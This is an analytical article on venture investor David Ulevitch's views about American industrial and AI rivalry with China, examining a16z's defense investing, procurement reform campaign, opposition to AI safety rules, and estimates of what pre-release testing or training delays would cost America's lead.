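# David Ulevitch on AI and American rivalry with China

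## What does David Ulevitch say about AI and China?

David Ulevitch is an American entrepreneur and investor, and a general partner at the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He leads American Dynamism, the firm's practice for companies in defense, energy, manufacturing, public safety and similar fields. In interviews, talks and essays, he treats American strength in technology and industry as a matter of national security, and China as the most important rival. He often discusses AI, but with less emphasis on who builds the best model than the phrase "AI race" might suggest.

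A venture capital firm raises money from large investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and uses it to buy shares in young private companies. Most of those companies return little, so the firm's profit comes from selling its stakes in the few that grow very large. "We sell cash for equity," Ulevitch said in an early 2026 interview, The Full Ratchet's *504. American Dynamism*, and he called that part of the job a commodity. He said a16z differs because it also provides services to its companies, including a Washington team that argues for startups in Congress. His policy views and his business are therefore closely connected, because a government that buys more from new defense companies is a better customer for companies his funds partly own.

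### From internet security to defense

Ulevitch began his career working on the Domain Name System, the directory that turns website names into the numbers computers use to find each other. In 2005 he founded OpenDNS to run a faster and safer version of it. Consumers used the product but would not pay for it, he told Arena Magazine's *Principals* in spring 2026, so after five years the company turned to business customers. Cisco, the networking company, bought it in 2015 for $635 million, according to his official profile, a16z's *David Ulevitch*. He stayed to run Cisco's security business, which had more than 5,000 employees, and there he first had the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as customers. He joined a16z in 2018 and made his first defense investment a year later. He has led investments in companies including Anduril, which builds autonomous weapons, the drone maker Skydio,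 and Flock Safety, whose cameras read license plates.

The name American Dynamism came from Katherine Boyle, an investor whom Ulevitch wanted to recruit. Ben Horowitz, who founded a16z with Marc Andreessen, tells the story in the firm's *Why Silicon Valley turned against defense (and how we're fixing it)*, an undated conversation with Andreessen, Boyle and Ulevitch. The speakers mention a national debt of $38 trillion and an incoming mayor of New York, which suggests it dates from late 2025.

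The practice's page, a16z's *America is Building again*, describes its aim as investing in companies that "support the national interest" and that have the government as a customer, a competitor or a key stakeholder. Ulevitch defined it even more loosely to The Full Ratchet, as anything that "makes the American dream more real": a home in a good neighborhood, decent schools, a short commute, a country able to defend itself. He names four main fields: defense, energy, public safety and space. He put the previous fund at about $600 million and the latest at almost $1.2 billion. Hoffman (2026), in *Tech CEOs need to leave their 'God complex' behind*, gives $1.776 billion, about the sum of the two, and calls the number carefully chosen.

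### Three things "race" can mean

Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) remarked that people who invoke a race with China rarely say what would count as winning. People use the term for at least three different contests.

One is to build the most capable model. Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser, described it on PBS as a scenario where AI keeps creating new economic and military capacities and latecomers struggle to catch up, so the first country to arrive keeps a lasting advantage. Sullivan said that would not quite be winner-take-all, but "winner take a heck of a lot." He added that many people, including heads of major American labs, believe we already live in this world.

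Another is diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, told Axios in September 2025 that the goal is for most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, and that "the metric is market share." A country could win by that measure with the second-best model if it were cheap and good enough. Diffusion at home also matters, because armies and ministries benefit only from the models they use.

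Then there is industrial capacity, the ability to make batteries, motors, chips and missiles in quantity. On this view, a country might have the best AI model and still lose a war because it could not build enough drones for the model to fly. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, makes the related point in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *What Winning the AI Race Really Means* that staying ahead takes more than having the most advanced models.

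A policy can help the United States in one contest and hurt it in another. For example, selling advanced chips abroad raises American market share but may shrink the American lead in models.

Ulevitch mostly emphasizes industrial capacity. When the host of The Full Ratchet raised "AI sovereignty" and asked what the United States could not make for itself, Ulevitch named missile parts, batteries and hospital saline. He then said it was fine for Taiwan to keep making many of the very small chips that AI computing relies on, while chips for missiles and guidance systems could be made at home. It would be hard to be so relaxed while believing that the first country to reach a certain model would win for good, since those chips train the models and are made across a strait from China. In the same interview he did rank the two countries in space, with the United States first "by a wide margin"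 and China second. His enthusiasm for the latest AI models was about programming, where he said they now write better code than he does.

### AI as the enabling technology

Ulevitch mostly describes AI as a technology that makes other things possible. In the late 2025 group conversation, he said that AI was changing computer vision, investigative tools, and the autonomy that robots and machine tools depend on, with large consequences for manufacturing. He argued that the established suppliers would not take advantage of this because they lack the talent and have old businesses to protect. In his account, startups have an opening because the government wants better equipment and there is a new way to supply it.

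His clearest example, from Arena Magazine, is a small, cheap weapon that can now use computer vision and autonomy to find and attack a target with no human intervening, even where jamming has cut the radio link. Once weapons are cheap and expendable, the side that can make more of them has an advantage, and so many of the motors, optics and batteries come from China. Part of his answer is also AI. "We can't replicate what they've done in Shenzhen," he said, referring to the Chinese manufacturing center, so American factories will have to rely on automation and software instead.

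He made the commercial version of this argument to Hoffman in March 2026, saying that factories full of reconfigurable robots, running at a high rate, can turn hardware into a high-margin business. That is a forecast, and his funds' returns depend on it. Hoffman thought the move from software to rockets and reactors tests whether venture investors' skills carry over, or whether they have talked themselves into sectors they like for political reasons.

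Robots combine AI and industrial capacity. In the group conversation, Andreessen called them AI in mechanical form, predicted that robotics would become the biggest industry ever built, and said that China is by default the country set up to build it. Ulevitch likewise called robotics "AI personified in physical form" and said it was much closer than people think, but the warning about China's default position was Andreessen's.

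### Allies, and the lesson of the vaccines

"We want American technologies in our allies' hands," Ulevitch said in the a16z conversation, and not necessarily other countries' technologies. He said a war can happen over there or here, and he would much rather it happened over there, so the allies there should have the best equipment. Horowitz had just argued that the United States could afford to defend everybody after the Second World War, but is now deep in debt and faces in China an economic superpower with very different ideas about how societies should work. He concluded that allies have to be able to defend themselves and will need the same products. Horowitz also said that a larger market improves the economics for the companies.

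This resembles Krishnan's race for market share, but Ulevitch was talking about defense equipment and did not say whose AI models or chips an ally should run. His later remarks also reveal a weakness in his argument. In early 2026 he warned that in a major war with China, a friendly supplier such as South Korea would keep its missile gyroscopes for itself. An ally deciding whether to depend on American weapons could expect the same of Washington.

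The conversation also covered whether America should respond to China with more central planning. Andreessen thought the country should instead become "more like us." Ulevitch cited Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 American program to develop and deliver Covid vaccines quickly. He said the government promised to distribute any vaccine a company could produce and otherwise "stepped aside," which led to three working vaccines, depending on how one counts, in record time. China failed, he said, because it could not draw on creativity and ingenuity.

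Both halves of the comparison need qualifying. Washington did much more than step aside. It put billions of dollars into developing and manufacturing vaccines, and ordered doses before anyone knew whether they worked. Chinese companies also produced vaccines, and the World Health Organization approved two of them for emergency use in 2021, though trials found them less effective against symptomatic illness than the American mRNA vaccines. The comparison still supports a narrower point, probably the one he needs, that a state can commit to buying a result and let companies compete over how to reach it. Horowitz gave another example from the moon race, when the government said it would buy any chip that met its specification. Ulevitch applied the lesson to defense procurement, which he thinks should reward what a company can deliver today over what it delivered twenty years ago. He did not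 extend it to the development of AI models.

### What he has said when, and what Horowitz said

Two recordings from 2025 appear relevant to China from their titles and topics, but their published descriptions do not give Ulevitch's positions. In *From Thesis to Meme to Fund*, from March, Ulevitch and Boyle (2025) discussed American competitiveness among the great powers and a list of startups chosen with the Indo-Pacific in mind. The firm's description does not mention AI. On December 3, he spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in a talk also available as a podcast episode. According to the summary of CSIS's *Investing in American Dynamism featuring David Ulevitch, General Partner at Andreessen Horowitz* (2025), the talk covers his views on the US-China technology competition and on whether a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment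 fund) is feasible.

The most sweeping claim associated with Ulevitch, that the entire world will lose if America loses its technological edge, is Horowitz's. Ulevitch repeats it in *Ben Horowitz on the Next Technology Era* (Horowitz and Ulevitch, 2026), an interview the firm posted on May 8, 2026, in which he mostly asks the questions. He attributes the claim to Horowitz and asks him to defend it.

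Horowitz's defense in the a16z recording starts from the Declaration of Independence. He argues that Americans hold their rights from God and not from the government, so no president or Congress can take them away, and people can stake their lives on an idea without fearing that the state will seize the result. He says no other country gives so many people a chance to contribute. In his account, America gained its influence by winning the Industrial Revolution with superior technology, and whether it will win the AI revolution is "an open question." This is an argument for American liberties more than for American dominance. It doesn't by itself show that the rest of the world loses if another country leads in technology, and Horowitz relies on the industrial precedent to support that claim.

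The comparison of the two countries on AI also came from Horowitz. He said people believed China was far ahead until ChatGPT appeared. He said China had in fact been well ahead in working AI into its military and bureaucracy, and he was surprised by how fast the United States was catching up. Ulevitch agreed with this point about diffusion and called this a moment of optimism.

Ulevitch himself added less. He asked how American Dynamism could reach allies that the United States depends on for supplies, naming Mexico, Canada and Latin America. He said that a robotics revolution was close and that allies would have a part in it. He also said the firm had placed "the largest bet in American history" on the country winning the next century of technology. The firm had just raised a little over $15 billion, which is less than the Apollo program's cost of about $25 billion, even before adjusting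 for inflation.

His emphasis shifted over these months from opportunity to crisis. In August 2025 he published an essay urging large investors to put money into national competitiveness, and at the end of that year he said America was in the "early innings" of a major comeback. By the spring of 2026 the United States had fired much of its missile stock in the war with Iran. He told Arena Magazine that the country was in "a very slow-moving crisis" that it did not feel, and that replacing the missiles would take years, not months.

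## Why does he want more investment in defense and industry?

Ulevitch thinks that the United States has stopped making too many of the things it would need in a crisis, and that large private investors are better placed than the government to rebuild that capacity. He argued this most fully in *Investing Capital to Defend the Nation*, an essay for a16z's website dated August 11, 2025 (Ulevitch, 2025).

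Ulevitch writes that bringing manufacturing home, deploying AI and expanding the energy supply are "about national survival," not jobs or gas prices, because a rival that controls essential goods can stop selling them. He says China dominates rare earth processing, semiconductors, solar and nuclear energy, and naval shipbuilding, and he calls these strategic weapons. This claim is weak for semiconductors, because China makes many older kinds of chip but Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones.

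Ulevitch describes tariffs and export controls as "playing defense." Tariffs tax Chinese goods and export controls keep American goods from China, but neither would supply batteries if Beijing cut off shipments. He says it would be worse if other countries did not want what America sells, or if America stopped producing things at all. Tariffs can make domestic production more profitable, but that helps only if someone pays for the factories, and Ulevitch wants investors to do so.

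He wants the money to come from pension funds, insurers, endowments and sovereign wealth funds. He argues that they can wait decades for a return, while company boards worry about the next quarter and venture capital is too small to provide enough alone. He also wants these investors to replace ESG, which weighs a company's environmental, social and governance record, with Global Competition and Innovation (GCI), which favors eight sectors that matter to national security, including semiconductors, energy, AI, biotech and space. He says investors wrongly classified some of the same assets under ESG or climate risk, so part of the change is relabeling. Weapons makers would gain more from the switch, because many ESG funds exclude them.

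Pension trustees have a legal duty to their members, so they need a financial reason to follow him. Ulevitch argues that no returns last without a secure country, and that no diversified portfolio can hedge against losing one. Supporters of ESG have long made the same kind of argument about climate change, and both have the same flaw. One fund's billion dollars barely changes the odds of a war, and the fund benefits from any added security even if it contributes nothing. A GCI investment therefore has to pay for itself. Sebastien Betermier, who directs a network of pension funds and related organizations managing more than $8 trillion, told IPE, a publication for pension investors, of "a real disconnect" between governments' hopes for private money and the results large investors need.

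### Where the 64 technologies come from

The essay's main statistic is that the United States led in 60 of 64 critical technologies in the early 2000s and now leads in seven, while China leads in 57. Ulevitch attributes the figures to a report by the Council on Global Competition and Innovation (CGCI). ITIF's profile of the council's president, *Christina Alfonso*, describes the council as an initiative championed by the Defense Department and a group of private executives to promote "market-led national security investments." The council therefore exists to promote the kind of investing Ulevitch recommends, and GCI shares its name. Alfonso's earlier companies worked on values-based investing and on reporting non-financial data, which is close to the ESG business that GCI is supposed to replace.

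The numbers almost certainly come from the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. Coughter, in a summary for the American nonprofit SSTI, cites the same figures from ASPI: the United States led in 60 of 64 technologies in 2003–2007, and in 2019–2023 China led in 57 and the United States in seven.

For each technology, ASPI takes the 10 percent of research papers that other researchers cite most and identifies which country produced the most of them over five years. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), published in ASPI's The Strategist, warns that this measures research performance and not a country's overall strength. Ulevitch omits that qualification when he writes that America "leads" in seven technologies.

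China ranks first in research on advanced aircraft engines, but its C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from a French-American venture. A researcher quoted in e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, a repost of a Nature news article, uses jet engines as an example of how published research can fail to produce engineering skill or commercial success. The tracker, which counts papers, is also a poor guide to frontier AI models, because leading AI companies keep much of their best work unpublished. China has just overtaken the United States in natural language processing, the research field behind chatbots, but the strongest models are still American.

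Ulevitch could cite a more alarming number from the newest edition. China led in 69 of 74 technologies in 2021–2025, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2026), which leaves at most five for the United States. In the previous edition, China led in 66 and the United States in eight, as the University of Utah's *Global Tech Landscape Shifts in ASPI's 2025 Critical Technology Tracker* reported. ASPI now sees a high risk of Chinese monopoly in 41 of the technologies, meaning that China publishes more than three times as much top research as its nearest competitor and has at least eight of the ten leading institutions. Advanced robotics and autonomous systems, on which Ulevitch's hopes for American factories and weapons rest, are both new to that group.

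The trend is real, but it supports a different remedy from Ulevitch's. The Strategist attributes America's decline to governments that spent too little on research and to large cuts by the current administration. Ulevitch uses the same data to argue that investors should lead, but pension funds rarely pay for the university science that ASPI counts.

Evidence about manufacturing supports his argument better. SCSP, a Washington think tank, finds that the United States lags China in technology-intensive manufacturing and is losing market share in machinery, electric vehicle batteries, pharmaceuticals and ships. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another think tank, spent 18 months studying what it calls national economic power industries. Its summary of the *National Economic Power Conference* (2026) warns of a "catastrophic defeat" by China, but calls on policymakers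 in Washington to prevent it.

### Ten thousand missiles

In February 2025 Ulevitch told Axios that the supply chain was probably the biggest defense problem that people don't discuss enough. He said it is hard to fight a robot war if you have no batteries, motors or actuators (the parts that make a machine move) because China won't ship them.

A year later, on The Full Ratchet, he gave the example of the United States needing 10,000 missiles during a war. Each missile needs a guidance system, a gyroscope to sense how it is turning, a rocket motor, an explosive and a metal casing, and many of those components come from overseas. The scarcest part limits how many missiles a factory can make, so a factory without gyroscopes can't make any. If the gyroscopes come from South Korea, he expects South Korea to keep them.

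Missiles sit in storage for years with their gyroscopes inside, so the Pentagon could also buy spare gyroscopes in advance. That might well cost less than building a new American industry. But the stockpile would cover only the first 10,000 missiles, and a long war would need more.

The United States could run short of munitions early in a major war, though estimates of how soon vary. In *Why America Needs Dynamic Defense Reform*, Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin (2025) wrote that some key munitions would run out within a week of war with a comparable power. a16z's later newsletter, *Defense Acquisition Reform*, quotes an estimate that munitions inventories would last three to four weeks in a conflict with China. It adds that the United States used about a quarter of its THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, in the 12-day war with Iran in 2025. "Production is deterrence," Ulevitch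 and his co-authors conclude. An enemy that expects America to replace its missiles quickly has less reason to hope it can outlast the supply.

Ulevitch told The Full Ratchet that China has sanctioned some of a16z's companies and that they can no longer buy Chinese batteries. He did not name them, but one is Skydio, a drone maker. Beijing sanctioned it in October 2024, and it had to ration batteries to its customers. This is stronger evidence than the gyroscope example because it has already happened, in peacetime, to an American company with military customers.

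Ulevitch would accept suppliers in Canada, Mexico, South America and perhaps Europe, as long as the United States could reach them during a conflict. Another article on the a16z site goes further, urging joint production with allies including Japan and South Korea, with shared investment in bottlenecks such as rocket motors. Joint production might solve some of the problem that Ulevitch wants to solve by moving factories, because an ally that needs American parts to finish its own missiles has a reason to keep shipping gyroscopes.

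Taiwan fails his test of reach, yet he accepts that it will go on making many of the very small chips used for AI. In a September 2025 article, he wrote with Boyle and Cronin that China is preparing to invade the island as early as 2027. These positions are partly compatible, because chips already installed in American data centers would keep working after an invasion, whereas missiles are gone once fired. A country that can't fix everything might sensibly start with missile parts. But AI is among the eight GCI sectors, and he is counting on automation to make American factories competitive, so losing the supply of new AI chips would badly hurt that plan. He has said that his list of dependencies is in descending order of priority, without explaining why these chips rank so low.

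### What the government has to do

Ulevitch writes in the essay that "investors — not government — hold the key," but his account of how a factory gets built gives the government a much larger role than this suggests.

Venture money pays for a company's early stages. Then, in an example Ulevitch gave The Full Ratchet, the government commits to spending $400 million with the company. That commitment makes future revenue more certain, so the company can use it to raise $200 million from other financial partners and build its factory. Lenders will also finance machines costing $3 million to $5 million each, because they can resell them if the company fails. The company still has to deliver before it can record the revenue, and setting up a supply chain and a production line may take 18 months. He said companies are also choosing states such as Arizona, New Mexico and Tennessee, which offer fast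 permits, electricity and help with hiring.

Government demand can also make a technology worth developing. Ulevitch sits on the board of Radiant Nuclear, which is developing small reactors to replace diesel generators. When a16z considered the investment, it assumed diesel might cost $8 a gallon. Ulevitch said fuel sometimes costs the military $200 a gallon by the time it reaches a forward base, and at that price almost any other source of power looks attractive.

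Other goods matter to the country but will never interest a venture fund. Ulevitch gives the example of hospital saline, where he sees no great business and says the government must step in. A Council on Foreign Relations task force found that private capital had retreated even from AI, quantum computing and biotechnology because of long development times and uncertain demand, according to HSToday's *U.S.–China Technology Competition Intensifies as Beijing Invests $900 Billion*. That is plausible for quantum computing and biotechnology but odd for AI, which has no shortage of investors. a16z writes that the "greatest catalyst of private sector investment is a durable demand signal," meaning a customer who will reliably keep buying, which in defense is the government.

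His case for private capital makes more sense as a claim about who should bear the risk of development. Sourcery's *How Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, & David Ulevitch Started a16z's American Dynamism* summarizes the model, in which investors fund the research and the government buys the finished product. If a drone doesn't work, investors bear the loss instead of taxpayers. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has begun to take some of that risk itself by buying direct stakes in private companies. Williams (2026) reports in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* that a Senate panel wants limits on the practice and a board to oversee it.

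### Did four of his five reforms pass?

In September 2025 a16z launched a campaign to change how the Pentagon buys things, with five proposals for the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. Ulevitch said on The Full Ratchet that he thought four of the five were included in the NDAA. He had forgotten which one was missing, but said "commercial first certainly is included."

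The table compares the requests in a16z's *Dynamic Tech Defense Reform* with the law that President Trump signed in December 2025. The right-hand column draws on a16z's newsletter and two law-firm summaries, Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* and Taft's *FY26 NDAA*.

| Reform | What a16z asked for | What Congress enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial first | Commercial products and procedures as the default, unless the Pentagon documents a need for something else | Wider powers to buy commercial products, but no such default |
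| Portfolio acquisition | Executives with authority over requirements, budget input and buying for a group of related capabilities | New portfolio acquisition executives |
| Past performance | Only a bad record counts, so newcomers are not at a disadvantage | Guidance that lets commercial work count as experience |
| Nontraditional contractors | A broader definition, so more companies avoid costly compliance rules | Relief from cost accounting standards, but a definition that a16z still finds too narrow |
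| Procurement staff | Evaluations that reward speed, efficiency and new approaches | Changes to evaluations along these lines |

Four out of five is a fair count if partial successes are included, but only portfolio acquisition and the staff evaluations became law roughly as requested. The commercial-first proposal, the one Ulevitch was sure about, lost its central demand, and a16z is asking Congress to include that demand and the broader definition in the next bill. The National Law Review is more optimistic because agencies must now provide a written, senior-level justification when they pass over a commercial product. In practice, that requirement may work much like a default. Field (2025), in *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA*, cautions that the law's effect will depend on how the department carries it out. Work on the next bill was still ahead in early November 2026, according to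 Federal News Network's *The terms that govern how companies bring innovation to government could be changing* (2026).

### What he stands to gain

Hoffman's figure of $1.776 billion for American Dynamism is probably the total of two funds. Sourcery confirms Ulevitch's figure of $600 million for the earlier fund, so a new fund of $1.176 billion would account for the rest. The total is an apparent reference to 1776, the year of American independence.

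Venture firms commonly charge investors about 2 percent a year and keep about a fifth of the profits. At that rate, $1.776 billion would bring in roughly $35 million a year in fees before any company succeeded. Easier procurement rules would also raise the value of the firm's stakes. The pension funds and endowments Ulevitch addresses are the sort of investors who put money into venture funds, and they could buy into his companies later, when the companies need larger sums. Ulevitch tells large investors to turn their attention to GCI "immediately," although the legal notice below the essay states that such posts "are not directed to any investors or potential investors."

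Ulevitch is open about the profit motive. Investing in American Dynamism "isn't just patriotic; it's financially rational," he writes, and he describes his practice's results as early but compelling. He gives no rates of return, so the financial claim remains unproven. He has since pointed to JPMorgan's $1.5 trillion security and resiliency initiative as a sign that other investors agree. Most of that sum is lending and other financing for clients, and the bank has set aside up to $10 billion for its own direct investments.

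Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, has studied how venture capital affects military norms. Schwarz argues that investors need a few companies to grow enormously and soon, which pushes them to promote urgency and reshape procurement in their own interest. Schwarz also argues that this need brings a preference for speed and disruption into decisions about lethal force, where caution matters more.

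The point about procurement suits a16z. Sheehy, a Republican senator, helped the firm's Washington team and wrote an article with Ulevitch's colleague Boyle backing the five reforms. They write that the country doesn't need more companies making "dating apps and yoga pants." This doesn't make the reforms wrong, and a startup with a better drone should be able to bid without a long record of government contracts. But the accounting rules that burden startups also help the government see what it is paying for, and a16z is badly placed to judge how many of those rules should go because it owns part of the startups.

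## Does rivalry with China count against slowing AI?

Ulevitch seems never to have said publicly whether AI development should slow down. His published interviews and essays contain no direct statement on a pause or on regulating frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), though he may have mentioned either in a little-noticed talk or social media post.

He comes closest in the announcement of the Machine Age Fund, which he signed with Horowitz and three other partners in August 2026. a16z raised $1.1 billion for the fund to invest in the hardware that AI runs on, from memory chips to data centers and robots. The partners want to "accelerate the physical buildout of AI" and call this "our social and national imperative." They don't mention China. They argue that hardware suppliers are used to growing 20 to 30 percent a year but now need triple-digit growth to meet demand.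 Someone could want more data centers and still want companies to wait before using their next model, and extra American computing power would make it easier to wait. But the fund would probably earn less if AI companies slowed down.

In March 2026 Ulevitch discussed who should set limits on AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its technology. CSIS's *Inside Anthropic's Standoff with the Pentagon* covers an ultimatum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the possibility that the government would label the company a "supply chain risk." Ulevitch told Hoffman he couldn't imagine putting himself in the position of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He did not want to be the person the military calls to ask whether it can "hit the enter button," and he trusts elected leaders, laws and oversight to settle such questions.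 Horowitz was harsher when Ulevitch interviewed him for a16z two months later. He said Anthropic had all the leverage and simply wanted out of the deal, and he denied there was any ethical conflict.

Ulevitch's view counts against a company overruling the government, but not against the government telling companies to wait. If Congress passed a law requiring this, his trust in the democratic system would be a reason to obey it.

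### The firm's case

His firm has been much more outspoken. In a 2023 essay opposing AI safety regulation, Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance," as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. He also noticed that the point was effective, saying that his AI policy conversations in Washington went very differently once somebody brought up China, according to Mollman (2023) in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the biggest threat to startups and described American technology supremacy as a "first class political issue."

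In 2024 a16z paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In August 2025 a16z and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Transformer reports that it raised over $100 million. The policies it opposes include those that "enable China to gain global AI superiority."

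These campaigns have mostly been about testing rules and state laws, which fall far short of a pause. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, a16z objects that if states pass conflicting laws, American developers will spend their resources on compliance and users will get their AI from countries such as China. Some of the firm's partners have gone further. In Semafor's 2025 interview *The US must win the AI race*, Anjney Midha, then a general partner, discussed DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose cheap model had startled Silicon Valley. He said its message to the West was: slow yourselves down if you like, but "we sure as hell aren't slowing ourselves down." That August, in *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) discussed how Washington had moved from "pause AI" to "win the AI race."

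President Trump has made the same argument. In May 2026 he called off an executive order on AI hours before the signing, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. The version he signed in June cut the period for voluntary pre-release government testing of models from ninety days to thirty, according to *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026).

As an argument against slowing down, the case needs four premises:

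- America's lead in AI models matters to its security.
- Slowing down would lose that lead.
- China would not slow down too.
- Losing the lead would do more harm than the slowdown prevents.

### A lead of six to nine months

David Sacks, an investor and former White House "AI czar," said in June 2026 that "we're only six to nine months ahead of China, so really, every month counts." He was arguing against an agency that would approve AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reported. A short lead suited his argument, but evidence for one came the next month, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (programming the parts of a website that users see). Sacks wrote, "This is how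 you lose the AI race," in a post quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*.

Front-end coding is only one skill. American models keep a clear lead across a wide range of tests, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. American companies also spend far more. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society who worked in China for most of the past twenty years, thinks much of that money is buying very little. He says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that Chinese labs come within 2 or 3 percent of American ones on benchmarks. That is compatible with an American lead of several months, because a small difference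 in score can take that long to close.

A lead like this has a real security benefit even if it is temporary. Sacks described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon." A country that gets such a model half a year before a rival can use it to find and fix security holes in its own banks and power grids before the rival can exploit them.

The lead would matter far more in Jake Sullivan's scenario, where the country that gets there first keeps a lasting advantage. Many people in Washington expect this to happen through artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at most intellectual work and help its owner build still better AI. If they are right, a lead of even a few weeks might matter. Graylin thinks they are wrong, because even a very intelligent system would need time to gather data, get tools and run physical experiments. He also doubts that either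 country would use its advantage to switch off the other's power grid, for the same reason that neither has used nuclear weapons against the other. His point about experiments is more convincing than his point about deterrence, because deterrence depends on the weaker side being able to hit back.

A few months' lead in models matters less to Ulevitch's argument than to his firm's, because a wait before the next frontier model would not delay a gyroscope factory. The wait might eventually slow the automation he is counting on, but factories haven't yet fully adopted existing models.

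### What would a delay cost?

The answer depends heavily on the policy. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of safety rules. He considered bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make large developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities. He guessed that the testing would cost a company about $25 million, which is 0.1 percent of the $25 billion minimum he gave for training a model such as GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for the next round of rules, such as outside audits.

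Alexander put America's advantage in computing power at about ten to one, so a 2 percent cost would reduce it to about 9.8 to one. He estimated that a tenfold advantage was worth a lead of one to two years. On those figures, the rules would shorten the lead by roughly three to six days. Even if he were wrong by a factor of five, they would shorten it by about a month at most.

Alexander contrasts this with selling advanced chips to China, which could cut the advantage to about two to one, according to estimates he cites from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. He points out that Sacks opposed safety regulation because of the race while working to loosen chip controls. Sacks argues that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into making its own. Whatever the merits of that policy, someone who thinks every month matters in the race needs to explain why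 chip sales would hurt the American lead less than safety regulation would.

But Alexander's estimate covered disclosure and testing, and Amodei has since proposed something more demanding. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, opposes a general pause but calls for outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The table shows how much of the lead estimated by Sacks would be lost if American progress stopped completely during the wait and China kept its pace.

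| Length of wait | Share of a nine-month lead | Share of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 22% | 33% |
| 90 days | 33% | 49% |

One wait would therefore use up between about a fifth and a half of the lead. This is a serious loss, and a16z would be right to say so. But the estimate is probably too high, because during the wait researchers could keep working with older models and the new model could still do other jobs.

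If American companies reached the threshold twice a year and waited each time, they would lose 120 to 180 days of their lead annually. With nothing to offset this, the lead would disappear in between one year and a little over two. The United States can easily absorb one such wait, but it might not be able to absorb repeated ones unless the policy also lengthened the lead, for example by enforcing chip controls.

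A delay at one company sets back American AI far less than these figures suggest. Anthropic announced in November that it would put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, around 1 percent of Sacks's lead. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors have not stopped, so a rule binding every American lab would presumably have a larger effect. The estimate weakens both sides' arguments, because the delay is very unlikely to make America lose the race to China but also gives very little extra time to prepare.

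### If China is copying

Chinese labs might progress more slowly without new American models to learn from, but the table holds their speed constant. Labs can learn from such models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale."

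If Chinese progress depends on American progress, the United States could slow both by slowing itself, without a treaty. mtslive's *America First* raises this possibility, which it calls speculative, and proposes measuring how much of each Chinese release derives from American models. If the answer were half, China would move at half speed during an American wait, and the share of the lead lost in a wait of 60 to 90 days would fall to between about a ninth and a quarter.

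Nobody knows how much of the narrowing gap between American and Chinese AI is due to distillation. In a November 2026 story, Reuters quoted an American official who said the US government considers distillation the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more likely. Graylin credits DeepSeek with new methods for making models cheaper, which it needed because it could not buy the best American chips, and copying alone does not easily explain how Kimi K3 beat American models at front-end coding.

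The effect on America's lead also depends on what is delayed. Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, usually through a public release. If an American company released a new model but held off using it for research, as Amodei's proposal might allow, Chinese labs could learn from it during those 60 to 90 days. The wait would then shorten America's lead by its full length. Delaying the public release would do more to slow copying, but the company could keep using the model for research, so the delay would do little about Amodei's worry that AI will help build stronger AI before people have checked it.

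The strength of a16z's warning about delays depends partly on how much Chinese labs rely on distilling American models. If they rely on it heavily, releasing better American models faster also helps China catch up. If they don't, America can't slow China by slowing itself, and the warning is stronger.

### Would China slow down too?

Graylin calls the belief that China would race ahead "complete BS," because China already regulates AI more than the United States or even Europe. He says regulators there have checked 700 or 800 models before release.

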